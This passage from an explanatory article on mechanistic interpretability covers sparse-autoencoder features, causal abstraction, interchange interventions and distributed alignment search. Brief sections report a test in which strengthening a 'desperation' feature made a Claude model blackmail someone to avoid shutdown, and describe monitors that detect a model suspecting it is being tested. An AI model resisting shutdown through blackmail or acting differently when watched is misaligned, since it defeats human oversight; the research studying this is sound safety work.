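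Another SAE, or another training run, might express the same information in different features. Let $T$ be an invertible function that maps each full setting of the old features to a setting of the new ones. $T$ is a bijective translation, so the causal models over the old and new features agree under matching interventions. But an intervention that sets a group of old features to constants might not translate into one that sets a group of new features to constants.

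Zaghw and colleagues show this with two features, $X_1$ and $X_2$, that are each 0 or 1 and each stand for one concept. Writing $\oplus$ for exclusive-or, they define new features

$$Y_1 = X_1 \oplus X_2, \qquad Y_2 = X_2.$$

When the new features have values $(y_1, y_2)$, the old features are $(y_1 \oplus y_2,\; y_2)$. The intervention $do(X_1 = 0)$ changes the old features to $(0, y_2)$, which corresponds to $(y_2, y_2)$ in the new features. It therefore copies the current value of $Y_2$ into $Y_1$ instead of setting a feature to a constant. The concepts also no longer have separate features, because the first is now $Y_1 \oplus Y_2$ and the second is $Y_2$, so both depend on $Y_2$.

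Their theorem identifies the changes that never cause such trouble. Suppose there are $B$ blocks. Every constructive abstraction built on them survives the change exactly when

$$T = \sigma \circ D, \qquad D = \mathrm{Diag}(D^{(1)}, \dots, D^{(B)}).$$

Each $D^{(b)}$ can be any invertible function of the features in block $b$ alone. The permutation $\sigma$ then moves features to new positions, provided that each feature's new position allows the same set of values as the old one. The guarantee also requires updating the record of which features belong to which concept.

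If $T$ has this form, setting a block to a constant in the old features sets the corresponding block in the new features to a constant, possibly a different one, so abstractions carry over. For the converse, Zaghw and colleagues consider the abstraction in which each concept is the complete value of its block. If this abstraction carries over, each old block must be recoverable from a single new block, so $T$ cannot mix blocks.

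A change that mixes blocks can still preserve a particular abstraction. For example, suppose there are four features, and one concept equals $X_1 \oplus X_2$ while the other equals $X_3 \oplus X_4$. Replacing $X_1$ with $X_1 \oplus X_3$ and $X_2$ with $X_2 \oplus X_3$ mixes the blocks, but both concepts stay the same because $X_3$ appears twice in the first and cancels out. The theorem shows only that any change outside the permitted class breaks at least one abstraction.

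Zaghw and colleagues conclude that whole blocks of features are the stable units of intervention. Two training runs might represent dogs and cats with different pairs of features, so setting the first feature to 0 could be a different intervention in each run. An intervention that sets the whole pair can be translated from one run to the other. However, a concept alone may not specify which features to set. If "animal" is 1 whenever the dog or the cat feature is active, setting "animal" to 1 could mean activating either of them, so the researcher needs an additional rule for choosing.

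To illustrate the theorem, Zaghw and colleagues trained eleven small autoencoders on artificial data. Two factors, each paired with a nuisance variable, generated every observation. Each autoencoder had two blocks of two numbers, and its decoder processed the blocks separately before adding the results. One autoencoder served as the reference, and only four of the other ten reconstructed the data accurately enough to keep.

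The researchers changed one factor by editing a block in the reference model, setting it to the nearest value that represented the new factor value. They then translated the edit to the four other models using maps fitted to pairs of encodings. In every case the output was close to what the true data-generating process would have produced. The normalised squared error was about 0.007 in the reference model and between 0.009 and 0.012 in the others, compared with about 0.008 for reconstructing the data without an edit.

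This test was easy because the autoencoders had the same additive structure as the data, and the researchers used labelled examples to find out which block represented which factor. In an ordinary SAE, nobody knows which features form a block, and the theorem doesn't provide a way to find out. It also assumes an invertible change between representations with the same number of features, so it doesn't directly apply to comparing a small SAE with a larger one. One solution may be to learn the blocks during training. Zaghw and colleagues mention block-sparse featurizers, which learn groups of directions and have recovered visual concepts that typically take up two to four dimensions.

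### Naming a feature

An SAE's features come without names. Researchers usually name them as they name neurons, from the passages that activate them most, but they also look at the words whose output scores each feature directly raises. Since an SAE can have millions of features, researchers often use language models to label them. *Automatically Interpreting Millions of Features in Large Language Models* describes an open-source system that writes such labels and introduces five ways of scoring them. Scores based on when a feature is active test a label only partly, because a causal variable also has effects.

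Goel, Kauvar and Turner, in Anthropic's *Circuits Updates* (2026), found two features in a Claude model, A and B, that both seemed to mean "green". Similar passages activated them, and both raised the scores of words related to green. Both were also active on the same word when the researchers asked the model for the colour of grass. Suppressing B changed the model's answer to "Red", but suppressing A made no difference.

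The explanation was that the two features influence different later features. Feature A mainly affects features for the numerical codes that programmers use for colours, while feature B affects features for naming colours, including one that makes the model say "green". Goel and colleagues then predicted that feature A would matter when the model was asked for the code for green. When they asked this and suppressed feature A, the model gave the code for blue. So "green" was a fair description of the inputs that activated feature A, but too broad a description of what the feature did.

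A test of this idea used ten groups of three to five features that looked alike. In each group, suppressing only one of the features changed the model's answer. Claude Opus 4.7 ranked the features in each group by how likely they were to have this effect. The score is 0 if the right feature always comes first and 1 if it always comes last, so random guessing would average 0.5.

| Information about each feature | Average score (lower is better) |
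|---|---|
| Passages that activate it most | 0.457 |
| Those passages and the words it promotes | 0.446 |
| Those passages and the later features it influences | 0.381 |
| All three | 0.355 |

The usual evidence was barely better than guessing. The groups were deliberately difficult, and ten is a small sample, so labels are probably more useful in general than the first row suggests. Adding the later features helped, but even the best score was closer to guessing than to perfect. The later features also need labels, which often come from the same sort of evidence.

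Features related to the same concept can differ in their effects on unsafe behavior. Goel and colleagues examined several features related to desperation in Claude Haiku 4.5, using a test where an AI assistant could blackmail someone to avoid being shut down. Only one of these features influenced later features about acting on desperation rather than discussing it. Strengthening that feature made the model resort to blackmail, while strengthening the others did not.

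### Translating activations into text

Anthropic's interpretability team long aimed for a full account of a network in terms of parts like these. *Interpretability team priorities update* (Lindsey, 2026) reports that over the past year the team has moved towards research that could help with safety immediately or within 6 to 18 months. A complete account has proved difficult, and other work is more urgent. For instance, Claude Mythos 5.2 can solve far more problems than its predecessors without writing out its reasoning, so people who read only its written reasoning may miss what it is doing. Google DeepMind's interpretability team announced a similar change in *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* (2025).

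Many of the newer tools turn activations directly into words. *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* (Gurnee, Sofroniew and colleagues, 2026) uses one such tool, the Jacobian lens, to find concepts that a model is ready to put into words. A Jacobian is a table of how much a small change in each input to a function changes each output. The lens averages these tables over many positions in many texts, so it names an activation by its likely effect on the model's output, whereas the usual labels for SAE features depend heavily on what activates them.

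Some positions add a lot of noise to the average. Ayonrinde and Lindsey (2026), in *Circuits Updates*, reduce this noise by sorting the activations into clusters, computing a separate average for each and mostly discarding the clusters that give poor results. In their tests, the modified lens was better at finding the intermediate quantities in a model's reasoning.

Much of the network's computation evidently uses variables that the lens doesn't detect. Anthropic reports that once the concept "France" is active in a form the lens can detect, a Claude model can use it to recall the country's capital, currency or continent. When researchers blocked all such representations, the model lost its more complex abilities but still wrote fluently and recalled simple facts.

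Natural language autoencoders (Fraser-Taliente et al.) resemble SAEs, but they describe an activation in paragraphs of text instead of a list of features. One copy of the language model, the verbaliser, receives an activation vector $h$ and writes a description $z$. A second copy, the reconstructor, predicts $h$ from $z$ alone. Training rewards the verbaliser for descriptions that let the reconstructor predict $h$ accurately. Anthropic explains that nobody knows what an activation really encodes, so the accuracy of the reconstruction serves as a proxy for the accuracy of the description.

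The causal variable is the entire residual stream at one layer and one token, and the text is a concrete interpretation of its current value. This interpretation doesn't require dividing the vector into features first. But the text doesn't specify which part of the vector encodes which claim, or how the claims depend on each other, so it doesn't provide a causal model of the parts.

Fraser-Taliente and colleagues measure the reconstruction by the fraction of variance explained,

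$$\mathrm{FVE} = 1 - \frac{\mathbb{E}\lVert h - \hat{h}\rVert^2}{\mathbb{E}\lVert h - \bar{h}\rVert^2},$$

where $\hat{h}$ is the reconstruction and $\bar{h}$ is the average activation. A perfect reconstruction scores 1, and guessing the average every time scores 0. The finished systems reached 0.6 to 0.8. Before the main training, when the verbaliser had learned only to summarise the preceding text, the score was typically already 0.3 to 0.4. So a good part of it may come from describing what the model has read, which is less informative than what the model makes of it.

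To test whether the two copies had developed a private code, Fraser-Taliente and colleagues paraphrased the descriptions, shuffled their points and translated them into French. The reconstructions became only slightly worse, which suggests that the ordinary meaning of the words carries most of the information.

But many of the claims are false. The descriptions often include details that aren't in the text the model has read, and further training did not make this less common. For example, a description of a passage about Korean historical records named a source that the passage never mentions. Claims about general themes were more reliable than specific details, and claims that recurred at several neighbouring tokens were more likely to be true. Deleting a true claim usually harmed the reconstruction more than deleting a false one, but the difference was too noisy to show whether an individual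 claim was true. All these checks concern claims about the text, and claims about the model's plans or beliefs are harder to verify.

Interventions provide some evidence about those. Opus 4.6 had to complete a rhyming couplet whose first line ended in "grab it". The description at the end of that line suggested that the model was planning to rhyme with "rabbit". The researchers edited the description to be about a mouse and passed the original and edited versions through the reconstructor. They then added a scaled version of the difference between the two results to the model's activations. The model's second line often ended in "mouse" or "house" after this change, but the intervention worked only about half the time and some of the lines were odd.

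Adding a "mouse" direction might make the word "mouse" more likely whatever the model had been planning. Another experiment avoids this problem. The researchers asked the model for an odd number, while hidden instructions indicated that even numbers would earn a reward, and it almost always gave an even one. When they changed "reward" to "penalty" in the description and edited the activations to match, the model gave odd numbers much more often than when they added a random direction. The edit changed only whether even numbers were rewarded or penalised, so this is better evidence that the description had captured something the model used to choose its answer.

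A description can also lead researchers to evidence outside the network. An early version of Opus 4.6 sometimes answered English questions in Russian or another language. The descriptions suggested that the model represented the user as a native speaker of that language, often before the text contained any plausible clue, so the researchers looked for and found training examples in which someone had translated the question into English but not the answer.

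No such record exists for a belief that the model never expresses, such as the belief that it is being tested. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues instead checked whether the descriptions mentioned testing more often when one would expect the model to suspect a test. The descriptions mentioned testing more often in safety tests than in real use, and less often after the researchers made the tests more realistic. The method flagged two of 50 transcripts from Anthropic's own programming work, both conversations about designing tests.

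Some of the monitors Anthropic runs on its deployed models are already based on tools that translate activations into text. According to Lindsey, they are not yet reliable enough to be a primary line of defence.

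## Causal abstraction: matching a network to variables with stated meanings

Causal abstraction starts from variables whose meanings the analyst already knows, whereas researchers have to discover what neurons, weights and learned features stand for after training. The analyst uses these variables to write a small causal model of how the network might do its task. She then proposes which part of the network corresponds to each variable, and intervenes on both the causal model and the network to check whether they respond in the same way.

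For the exclusive-or network, the high-level model could be

$$O = a \text{ OR } b, \qquad A = a \text{ AND } b, \qquad Y = O - A.$$

The low-level model is the network, with hidden neurons $h_1 = \mathrm{relu}(a+b)$ and $h_2 = \mathrm{relu}(a+b-1)$ and output $y = h_1 - 2h_2$. Both models give the right answer on all four inputs, but this is weak evidence that they work the same way. LIME also fits its formulas only to a network's outputs. Geiger and colleagues point out that LIME therefore gives the same explanation for any two networks that behave alike, whatever happens inside them.

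Finding information about $A$ in the hidden layer would not be enough either. Researchers often look for such information with a probe, a classifier trained to predict some quantity from a network's activations. Millière and Buckner, in *Interventionist Methods for Interpreting Deep Neural Networks*, compare this to working out a word from the ripples made by block letters thrown into a pond. Someone with the right equipment might manage it, but the pond doesn't represent the word. A probe tests only the first of three conditions in the account of representation they use. On that account, an activation pattern must carry information about a feature, influence behaviour in a way that suits the task, and be capable of misrepresenting the feature.

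### What makes one causal model an abstraction of another

Geiger and colleagues start from a broad relation that they call exact transformation, which requires two translations. The function $\tau$ turns a full setting of the network's variables into a full setting of the high-level variables, and $\omega$ turns interventions on the network into interventions on the high-level model. The high-level model $H$ is an exact transformation of the network $L$ if, for every intervention $I$ that $\omega$ covers,

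$$\tau(L_I) = H_{\omega(I)}.$$

Here $L_I$ denotes the values of all the network's variables under $I$. Intervening on the network and then translating the result gives the same answer as translating the intervention and carrying it out in the high-level model. If one intervention extends another by setting further variables, its translation must also extend the other's translation.

This allows $\tau$ to compute a high-level variable from every neuron at once. Constructive abstraction, the relation in Zaghw and colleagues' theorem about blocks of features, is stricter because $\tau$ must compute each high-level variable from its own separate group of network variables. Network variables that the high-level model ignores go into a leftover group.

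Sander Beckers and Joseph Halpern made this idea explicit in 2019. *Causal Abstractions, Categorically Unified* (Englberger and Dhami, 2025) adapts one of Beckers and Halpern's examples, in which 100 people vote for or against a proposition after a campaign airs one, both or neither of two advertisements. A high-level model might replace the individual votes with one total for each group of people whom the advertisements affect in the same way. Many different sets of voters can produce a total of 30, so the simplification works only if nothing else in the high-level model depends on which 30 they were.

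Geiger and colleagues show that every grouping of this kind combines three operations: ignoring some variables, merging several variables into one, and merging several values into one. They illustrate merging values with the philosopher Stephen Yablo's example of a bird trained to peck at anything red. The bird pecks at a crimson target but would also have pecked at a scarlet one, so it would be misleading to say that it pecked because the target was crimson. A variable with the values "red" and "not red" describes the cause better than one that lists every shade.

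Merging values can also lose something the network needs, as it does in one of Geiger and colleagues' own examples. Their network computes the larger of two positive numbers:

$$Z = \tfrac{1}{2}\big[\mathrm{relu}(x_1 - x_2) + \mathrm{relu}(x_2 - x_1) + \mathrm{relu}(x_1 + x_2)\big]$$

The proposed high-level model merges the first two neurons into a variable that records only which number is larger, and then returns that number. On input (5,3), both models return 5. If the first two neurons are then set to 1 and 0, their values on input (2,1), the network returns ½(1 + 0 + 8) = 4.5. The high-level model still returns 5, because the first number is larger on both inputs. The results differ because the network's output depends on the size of the difference between the numbers, which the merged variable leaves out. This intervention shows that the high-level model is not a constructive abstraction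 of the network, although Geiger and colleagues present it as one.

### Interchange interventions

Neurons can take infinitely many values, and most of their settings don't correspond to anything in the high-level model, so researchers usually test only values that the network produces without intervention. An interchange intervention runs the network on one input, the base, while giving some variable the value it takes on another input, the source. Many papers call this activation patching. Huang and colleagues used it to test whether a neuron carried a year from the prompt to the answer. In causal abstraction, the analyst makes the matching swap in the high-level model and compares its output with the network's.

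In Geiger and colleagues' construction, the researcher states what the inputs and outputs mean and chooses a group of network variables for each high-level variable. These choices determine what the groups' values mean, so she doesn't have to decide that in advance. When an input puts a group into some state, that state stands for the high-level variable's value on the same input. For example, if $h_2$ is matched with $A$, then $h_2 = 1$ stands for "both inputs are on" and $h_2 = 0$ stands for "at least one is off". A value of 0.5 has no meaning, because no input produces it.

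The construction fails if two inputs produce the same state but give the high-level variable different values. For example, $j_1 = h_1 - 2h_2$ is 0 on both (0,0) and (1,1). Since $O$ is 0 on the first input and 1 on the second, $j_1$ cannot stand for $O$.

Interchange intervention accuracy (IIA) is the share of swaps after which the two outputs agree. If $P$ is a set of pairs, each with a base $b$ and a source $s$, then for a variable $X$

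$$\mathrm{IIA} = \frac{1}{|P|}\sum_{(b,s)\in P} \mathbf{1}\big[L_{X \leftarrow s}(b) = H_{X \leftarrow s}(b)\big].$$

$L_{X \leftarrow s}(b)$ is the network's output on the base $b$ when the part matched with $X$ is set to the value it has on the source $s$, and $H_{X \leftarrow s}(b)$ is the corresponding output of the high-level model. The bracket is 1 if the two outputs are equal and 0 otherwise. If the base and source were always the same input, IIA would measure only how often the two models' outputs match without an intervention.

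IIA is an average, so it can be high even when the explanation fails badly on a few inputs. Beckers and colleagues proposed using the largest error instead. Geiger and colleagues leave the choice to the user, and note that safety may require a perfectly faithful interpretation in some situations.

Researchers can test every swap in a small network. Geiger and colleagues hand-wrote the weights of a network that takes two pairs of shapes and returns "true" if both pairs match or neither does. Three shapes give only 81 inputs, and so 6,561 combinations of a base and one source and 531,441 combinations of a base and two sources. The network matched their high-level model on all of them. Nobody can list all the inputs to a language model, so researchers test a sample.

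### Testing the exclusive-or network

With (1,1) as the base and (1,0) as the source, we swap the variable matched with $A$. In the high-level model, $A$ falls from 1 to 0 and $O$ stays at 1, so the model predicts $Y = 1$.

If we match $O$ with $h_1$ and $A$ with $h_2$, the swap is $do(h_2 = 0)$, and the network returns 2 instead of the predicted 1. If we instead match $O$ with $k_1 = h_1 - h_2$ and $A$ with $k_2 = h_2$, the swap is $do(k_2 = 0)$, and the network returns 1, as predicted.

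The full test has 16 combinations of base and source for each of the two variables, or 32 swaps in total. If the outputs must be exactly equal, the neurons match the high-level model on 20 of the 32 swaps, an IIA of 62.5%. The $k$ coordinates match it on all 32.

The result also depends on what counts as the same output. Suppose we check only whether $y$ is above 0.5, so that 2 and 1 both mean "yes". The plain neurons then pass all 32 swaps, because even their wrong values fall on the correct side of 0.5. Tests of language models usually apply a similar standard, comparing only the word the model outputs and ignoring its probability.

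Although the neurons fail the exact test, they agree perfectly with a different high-level model, in which $C$ is the number of inputs that are on and $Y = C - 2A$. A failed test counts against one proposed explanation in one set of coordinates, but it doesn't make the neurons meaningless.

### Variables spread over several neurons

Even under the looser standard, neurons do not always match the high-level variables. *Finding Alignments Between Interpretable Causal Variables and Distributed Neural Representations* (Geiger, Wu et al., 2023) describes a network that computes AND by rotating its two inputs through 20°, adding the results and subtracting 1.8. It returns "true" if the total is positive. In the high-level model, $V_1$ stores the first input, $V_2$ stores the second, and the output is true if both inputs are true.

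On the base (0,1), the hidden neurons are −0.34 and 0.94. On the source (1,1), they are 0.60 and 1.28. Replacing the base value of $V_1$ with its source value makes both variables in the high-level model true, so that model predicts "true". Swapping the first neuron in the same way gives 0.60 + 0.94 − 1.8 = −0.26, which means "false". But if we first undo the rotation, the hidden layer is (0,1) for the base and (1,1) for the source. Swapping the first coordinate then gives (1,1), and rotating this forward again gives 0.60 + 1.28 − 1.8 = 0.08, which means "true".

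Geiger, Wu and colleagues call such a swap a distributed interchange intervention. In the corresponding form of abstraction, an alignment map, which can be any invertible function, re-expresses the network's activations in new coordinates, and a constructive abstraction must hold in those coordinates. *Finding Alignments* defines the swaps, but *Causal and Compositional Abstraction* (2026) notes that earlier work on them did not define a corresponding form of abstraction, and defines one.

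Beckers and Halpern conjectured that, under a few technical conditions, a relation called strong abstraction is always constructive. Englberger and Dhami say there are counterexamples, and connect them with concepts that don't correspond to individual variables, as is common in neural networks.

Even the distributed version needs separate coordinates for separate variables. The small network that stored French, poetry and computer code in two neurons has only two coordinates, however we choose them, so its three features can't each have their own. Englberger and Dhami discuss a similar case, with three concepts in a plane, and it requires a more general definition.

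### Distributed alignment search

Trying every group of neurons takes a lot of computation and may still miss the right coordinates. Geiger, Wu and colleagues introduced distributed alignment search (DAS), which finds the coordinates by training.

The analyst chooses a high-level variable, where in the network to look for it (such as the residual stream at one layer and token), and the number of dimensions $k$ it may occupy. *A Mechanistic Understanding of Pronoun Fidelity in LLMs* (2026) notes that standard DAS requires a manual search over $k$. A later version, boundless DAS, learns $k$ during training.

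She then collects pairs of inputs and uses the high-level model to compute the output that each swap should produce. This target output may differ from the correct answer for the base input. For the exclusive-or swap above, the target is 1, although the correct answer for the base input (1,1) is 0.

Training starts with $k$ random directions at right angles to each other. In the form that *Arithmetic in the Wild* (2026) uses, these are the columns of a matrix $R$. If $h_b$ and $h_s$ are the activations on the base and the source, the swap produces

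$$h' = h_b + R R^{\top}(h_s - h_b).$$

The product $R^{\top}(h_s - h_b)$ gives the difference between the source and the base along the chosen directions. Multiplying by $R$ turns this difference into a change in the activations, and the components orthogonal to those directions keep their base values.

The network continues from $h'$ to an output. DAS uses gradient descent to adjust $R$ and reduce the error between this output and the target. The network's own weights and the high-level model stay fixed. After training, the analyst measures IIA on held-out pairs.

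A rotation is easy to invert, but it can't represent every alignment map. The change from $h_1$ and $h_2$ to $k_1$ and $k_2$ is not a rotation, and no rotation makes the exclusive-or network pass the exact test. Suppose $A$ occupies the direction $(r_1, r_2)$, which has length 1. If the source's hidden layer differs from the base's by $(\Delta_1, \Delta_2)$, a swap changes $y$ by

$$(r_1\Delta_1 + r_2\Delta_2)(r_1 - 2r_2).$$

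With base (0,0) and source (1,0), $A$ is 0 on both inputs, so $y$ must not change. This requires $r_1 = 0$ or $r_1 = 2r_2$. With base (1,1) and source (1,0), $y$ must rise by 1, which requires $r_1 = r_2$ or $r_2 = -2r_1$. No direction satisfies both requirements.

### Equality and entailment

Geiger, Wu and colleagues first tested DAS on networks they had trained to compare two pairs of objects, the same task as the one with shapes. The high-level model computes whether the left pair matches, whether the right pair matches, and whether those two answers are the same. An alignment between the network and this model that was no better than chance would score about 50%.

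In the first layer of a network with 16 neurons per layer, DAS reached an IIA of 100% when each of the two equality variables had eight dimensions, and 88% when each had one. Matches that used the neurons directly reached at most 73%. In the third layer, DAS scored no better than chance. These scores are the best of three runs on the training pairs, so they may be somewhat too high.

A subspace that appears to record whether the left pair matches might instead record the two objects, which later layers then compare. To check this, Geiger, Wu and colleagues searched the subspace for the identity of the first object. Their search did no better than chance, which supports the original interpretation.

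The same check gave a different result for BERT, a language model fine-tuned to judge whether one sentence follows from another. The sentences in each pair differed by one word. For instance, "a man is talking to someone in a taxi" implies the same sentence with "car". DAS found a subspace that matched the variable "the first word entails the second" with an IIA of 100%. But DAS could also split this subspace into two parts, one for each word's identity, with an IIA of up to 98%. The subspace was therefore storing the two words rather than the relation between them, even though its IIA was as high as that of the equality variable.

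They also applied DAS to untrained networks with random weights. DAS could not raise IIA above chance when the hidden layer was small, but IIA rose when the layer was far larger than the input, because DAS had more random structure to search. A high IIA is therefore less impressive when the search has a lot of freedom.

According to *Certified Interventional Fidelity*, Wu and colleagues showed in 2023 that DAS can scale to large language models.

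### How neurons, learned features and aligned subspaces compare

*MIB*, a benchmark for mechanistic interpretability (Mueller, Geiger and colleagues, 2025), compared several methods on the same high-level models and input pairs. One task was adding two-digit numbers, where the high-level model has a variable for carrying the one. If the base is 17 + 25, which requires a carry, and the source is 30 + 47, which does not, replacing the base's carry value with the source's should change the answer from 42 to 32.

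Another task used multiple-choice questions. The high-level model finds the position of the right answer and then looks up the letter at that position. If the source question has its answer in a different position and uses different letters, swapping in its position should produce a different output from swapping in its letter, so the test can distinguish the two variables. A third task used questions about a city's country, continent or language.

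DAS learned new directions for each variable. Mueller and colleagues also tested three other kinds of features: the individual numbers in the activation vector, its principal components (the directions in which the activations vary most), and the features of a ready-made SAE. For each of these, they trained a mask to select which features to swap. As a baseline, they also swapped the whole vector. The table gives the IIA for Llama-3.1-8B at the best layer for each method.

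| What the swap changes | Position of the answer | Continent | Language | Carried one |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Subspace found by DAS | 93% | 77% | 66% | 66% |
| Selected individual numbers | 66% | 69% | 59% | 64% |
| Selected principal components | 76% | 78% | 53% | 61% |
| Selected SAE features | 66% | 73% | 53% | 60% |
| Whole vector | 69% | 61% | 58% | 46% |

DAS was generally the best method, and SAE features were usually no better than individual numbers. Mueller and colleagues don't find DAS's success surprising, since it is the only method that uses the high-level model to learn its features. The SAEs learned their features without information about the high-level variables, and the mask could only choose among those features. SAE features might still have clear meanings that don't correspond to the benchmark's variables.

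The results are also consistent with Arora and colleagues' success with neurons, because their circuits used MLP neurons, while the individual numbers in this table come from the residual stream.

In the tests on cities, a swap that did nothing would score about 50%. Half of the questions concerned a different attribute from the one the researchers swapped, so their answers should have stayed the same. This baseline makes the city scores less impressive, and the 66% for language is a weak result.

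Mueller and colleagues found only weak evidence of the carry variable in Llama-3.1-8B, and their results in the smaller Gemma-2-2B were no better than chance. They suggest that the models may not use such a variable, or may store it in a way that no set of linear directions can capture, but a failed search can't show which is true.

*Findings of the BlackboxNLP 2025 Shared Task* (Arad, Belinkov and colleagues, 2025) reports later entries to the benchmark. One team added nonlinear functions to DAS. In Llama-3.1-8B, the team's simpler version raised the best scores from 83% to 89% for continent, from 64% to 79% for country and from 70% to 79% for language, but did not improve results for the carry variable. Arad and colleagues warn that a nonlinear method may itself learn to compute the variable instead of finding it in the network, and want more controls to rule this out.

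*From Directions to Regions* (2026) describes MFA, a method that learns features without a high-level model and has also come close to DAS. MFA decomposes activations according to their local geometry and uses a mask to select features, as the benchmark does for SAEs. It beat DAS on the continent variable and, in Llama-3.1-8B, came within two points of it on the other city variables. On the multiple-choice questions, it scored up to 15 points higher than SAEs. The weak results for SAEs therefore don't mean that a researcher must know the variables before learning useful features.

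### Where the meaning comes from

The IIA calculation does not use the words "AND" and "OR". The analyst gives $A$ its meaning by defining it as 1 if both inputs are on and 0 otherwise, and the alignment map then assigns this meaning to $k_2$. The test provides evidence that the network uses $k_2$ the way the high-level model uses $A$.

The match assigns a meaning to a whole subspace, not to individual neurons. In BERT, the best match used 256 rotated dimensions for the relation between the two words and another 256 for whether the sentences contained a negation. All 512 dimensions were combinations of the same 768 neuron activations, so a single neuron could contribute to both variables.

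A match also holds only for the task and inputs the researchers tested. They usually leave out inputs the network gets wrong, so even a perfect score may not explain its mistakes. Li, Tan and colleagues (2026) show in *Bucketing the Good Apples* how much the remaining inputs can differ. They sort these inputs into groups in which almost every swap works in both directions, then look for what the inputs in each group have in common.

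In one experiment, Li and colleagues trained GPT-2 Small to compute $(o_1 \text{ AND } o_2) \text{ OR } o_3$, where each $o$ is the result of a simple comparison. DAS matched the final answer with a subspace in layer 7, at an IIA of about 78%. In the largest group of inputs where this match worked, $o_1 \text{ AND } o_2$ was nearly always false, so the final answer nearly always equaled $o_3$. The subspace could therefore match the final answer on those inputs while tracking only $o_3$. They then added a variable for $o_1 \text{ AND } o_2$ and repeated the analysis, which recovered the whole formula and ruled out the logically equivalent $(o_1 \text{ OR } o_3) \text{ AND } (o_2 \text{ OR } o_3)$ as the model's method.

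Another experiment used prompts that describe ten people and what each did, followed by a question about one of them. The proposed high-level variable was that person's position in the list. In Gemma-2-2B, only 24% of input pairs passed the test in both directions, but IIA was 90% when the question concerned one of the first three people or the last. Position in the list is therefore a good description of what the model uses at the ends of the list but a poor one for the middle.

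Li and colleagues also tested a subspace of Llama-3.1-8B meant to represent a city's language. They found it with a version of DAS designed to change one attribute without affecting the others, but the subspace's IIA on new pairs was only 14.3%. IIA was about 98% when both cities were English-speaking or both were Spanish-speaking, but those swaps should leave the answer unchanged, so a subspace with no effect on the answer would also pass.

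## Alignment maps without limits can fit almost any algorithm

Distributed alignment search (DAS) normally looks only for rotations. No rotation makes the exclusive-or network pass the exact test, but another invertible map does. Searching a wider class of maps can find such a map, but Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025) showed in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma* that it can also make the test far too easy to pass. If the map can be any invertible function, almost every network matches almost every algorithm for its task, where an algorithm is a high-level model such as "compute OR, compute AND and subtract".

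### The theorem and its assumptions

The theorem concerns interchange interventions, which give a variable only values that it takes on some input. It states that any algorithm is an abstraction of any network under some alignment map, provided that five assumptions hold:

1. The inputs are countable, so one could number them 1, 2, 3 and so on, even if the list never ends. Texts and digital images meet this condition.
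2. No layer loses information about the input, so two different inputs never produce the same activations.
3. Every output is reachable from every layer. For each possible answer, some setting of the layer's activations makes the network prefer that answer, with no tie.
4. The algorithm fits into the network. Each of its variables can have its own neuron, in an order that respects the order of the algorithm's steps, and every layer has at least one neuron left over.
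5. The network solves the task, so it gives the same answers as the algorithm when nobody intervenes.

The exclusive-or network violates the second assumption because the inputs (0,1) and (1,0) both produce the hidden values (1,0). Larger networks seem to satisfy it. Sutter and colleagues proved that, ignoring rounding, a transformer with random weights loses no information with probability 1. They also tested 1.28 million inputs to a small trained network and found no two with the same activations. The third assumption can fail in a language model whose last layer is too narrow to make every token the top choice, but this seems rare in practice.

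The fifth assumption limits "any algorithm" to algorithms for the task the network performs. If a network adds numbers, the theorem implies that it matches every method of adding them that is small enough to fit, but not that it also sorts them.

### Building a map that always passes

A small example shows how the proof works. Suppose a network copies its two inputs into its hidden layer, so that $p = a$ and $q = b$, and outputs "yes" if $|p - q|$ is above ½. The network computes exclusive-or, and no part of it computes AND. The algorithm we want to match has one variable, $A = a \text{ AND } b$, and outputs "yes" if at least one input is on and $A$ is 0.

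First, we give each hidden state new coordinates $c$ and $d$:

| Input | $(p, q)$ | $(c, d)$ | $A$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| (0,0) | (0,0) | (1,1) | 0 |
| (0,1) | (0,1) | (2,2) | 0 |
| (1,0) | (1,0) | (3,3) | 0 |
| (1,1) | (1,1) | (4,4) | 1 |

Either new coordinate is enough to identify the input. We match $A$ with $c$, so $c = 4$ stands for $A = 1$ and the other three values stand for $A = 0$.

With (1,1) as the base and (0,0) as the source, swapping $c$ gives $(c, d) = (1, 4)$. No input produces this pair, so we can choose which activations it corresponds to, as long as no other pair corresponds to them. The algorithm predicts "yes", because $A$ is now 0 and at least one of the base inputs is on. We let (1,4) correspond to $(p, q) = (3, 0)$, which makes the network output "yes". With (1,0) as the base and (1,1) as the source, the swap gives (4,3) and the algorithm predicts "no", so we choose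 $(p, q) = (5, 5)$.

We can treat all 12 such mixed pairs this way. In the other four swaps, the base and source are the same input, so nothing changes. The network therefore passes all 16 swaps, giving an interchange intervention accuracy (IIA) of 100%. But this isn't evidence that the network computes AND, because we put the right answers into the map ourselves. We could match a different algorithm by choosing different activations for the 12 pairs.

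The general proof does this layer by layer. Only countably many activation vectors occur, but a coordinate can take uncountably many values, so the alignment map can make every coordinate identify the whole vector. Uncountably many activation vectors also lead to any given answer, since a small enough change in the activations leaves the top answer the same. An unused vector with the right answer is therefore always available. The leftover neuron takes the role of $d$ and records the base input.

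The example also shows that the network only needs to solve the task for swaps that change nothing. For every other swap, the map can supply the right answer even if the network would normally give the wrong one.

### Matching untrained networks

The theorem establishes that a suitable map exists, but not that training can find it. Sutter and colleagues tested whether it can by running DAS with three kinds of map. The identity map leaves the neurons as they are, so the only choice is which ones to swap. The linear maps were rotations, with reflections also allowed. The non-linear maps were reversible neural networks. Each layer splits a vector into two parts and adds a function of one part to the other. Subtraction undoes this step, so the map is always invertible, and adding layers makes it more flexible.

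They first repeated the test from the original DAS study in which a three-layer network compares two pairs of objects. With linear maps, IIA for the algorithm that computes the two equalities separately fell substantially in the third layer, as in the original study. With a 10-layer reversible network as the map, IIA was almost perfect in every layer. The earlier conclusion about where the network stores these variables therefore depended on the choice of map. In untrained networks with random weights, the most flexible maps reached an IIA of over 80% in the first layer.

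One algorithm for this task, which copies the first object and leaves all the comparisons for later, had an IIA of around 50% with every kind of map. The reversible networks were probably too small to represent the function that the proof describes. When Sutter and colleagues trained a map on 1,000 examples, it scored over 99% on those examples, but with 1.28 million examples it never exceeded 55% even on the training data. The activations still contained the first object's identity, but inputs that agreed on both equalities could have almost identical activations, which makes them hard for a map to separate.

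The second task used language models. After "Ann and Bob went to the shop. Bob gave the milk to", a model should continue with "Ann". The algorithm has a variable for whether the giver is the first or second person named, and its value determines which name to output. Sutter and colleagues tested Pythia models with 31, 70, 160 and 410 million parameters. Only the two larger models learn the task.

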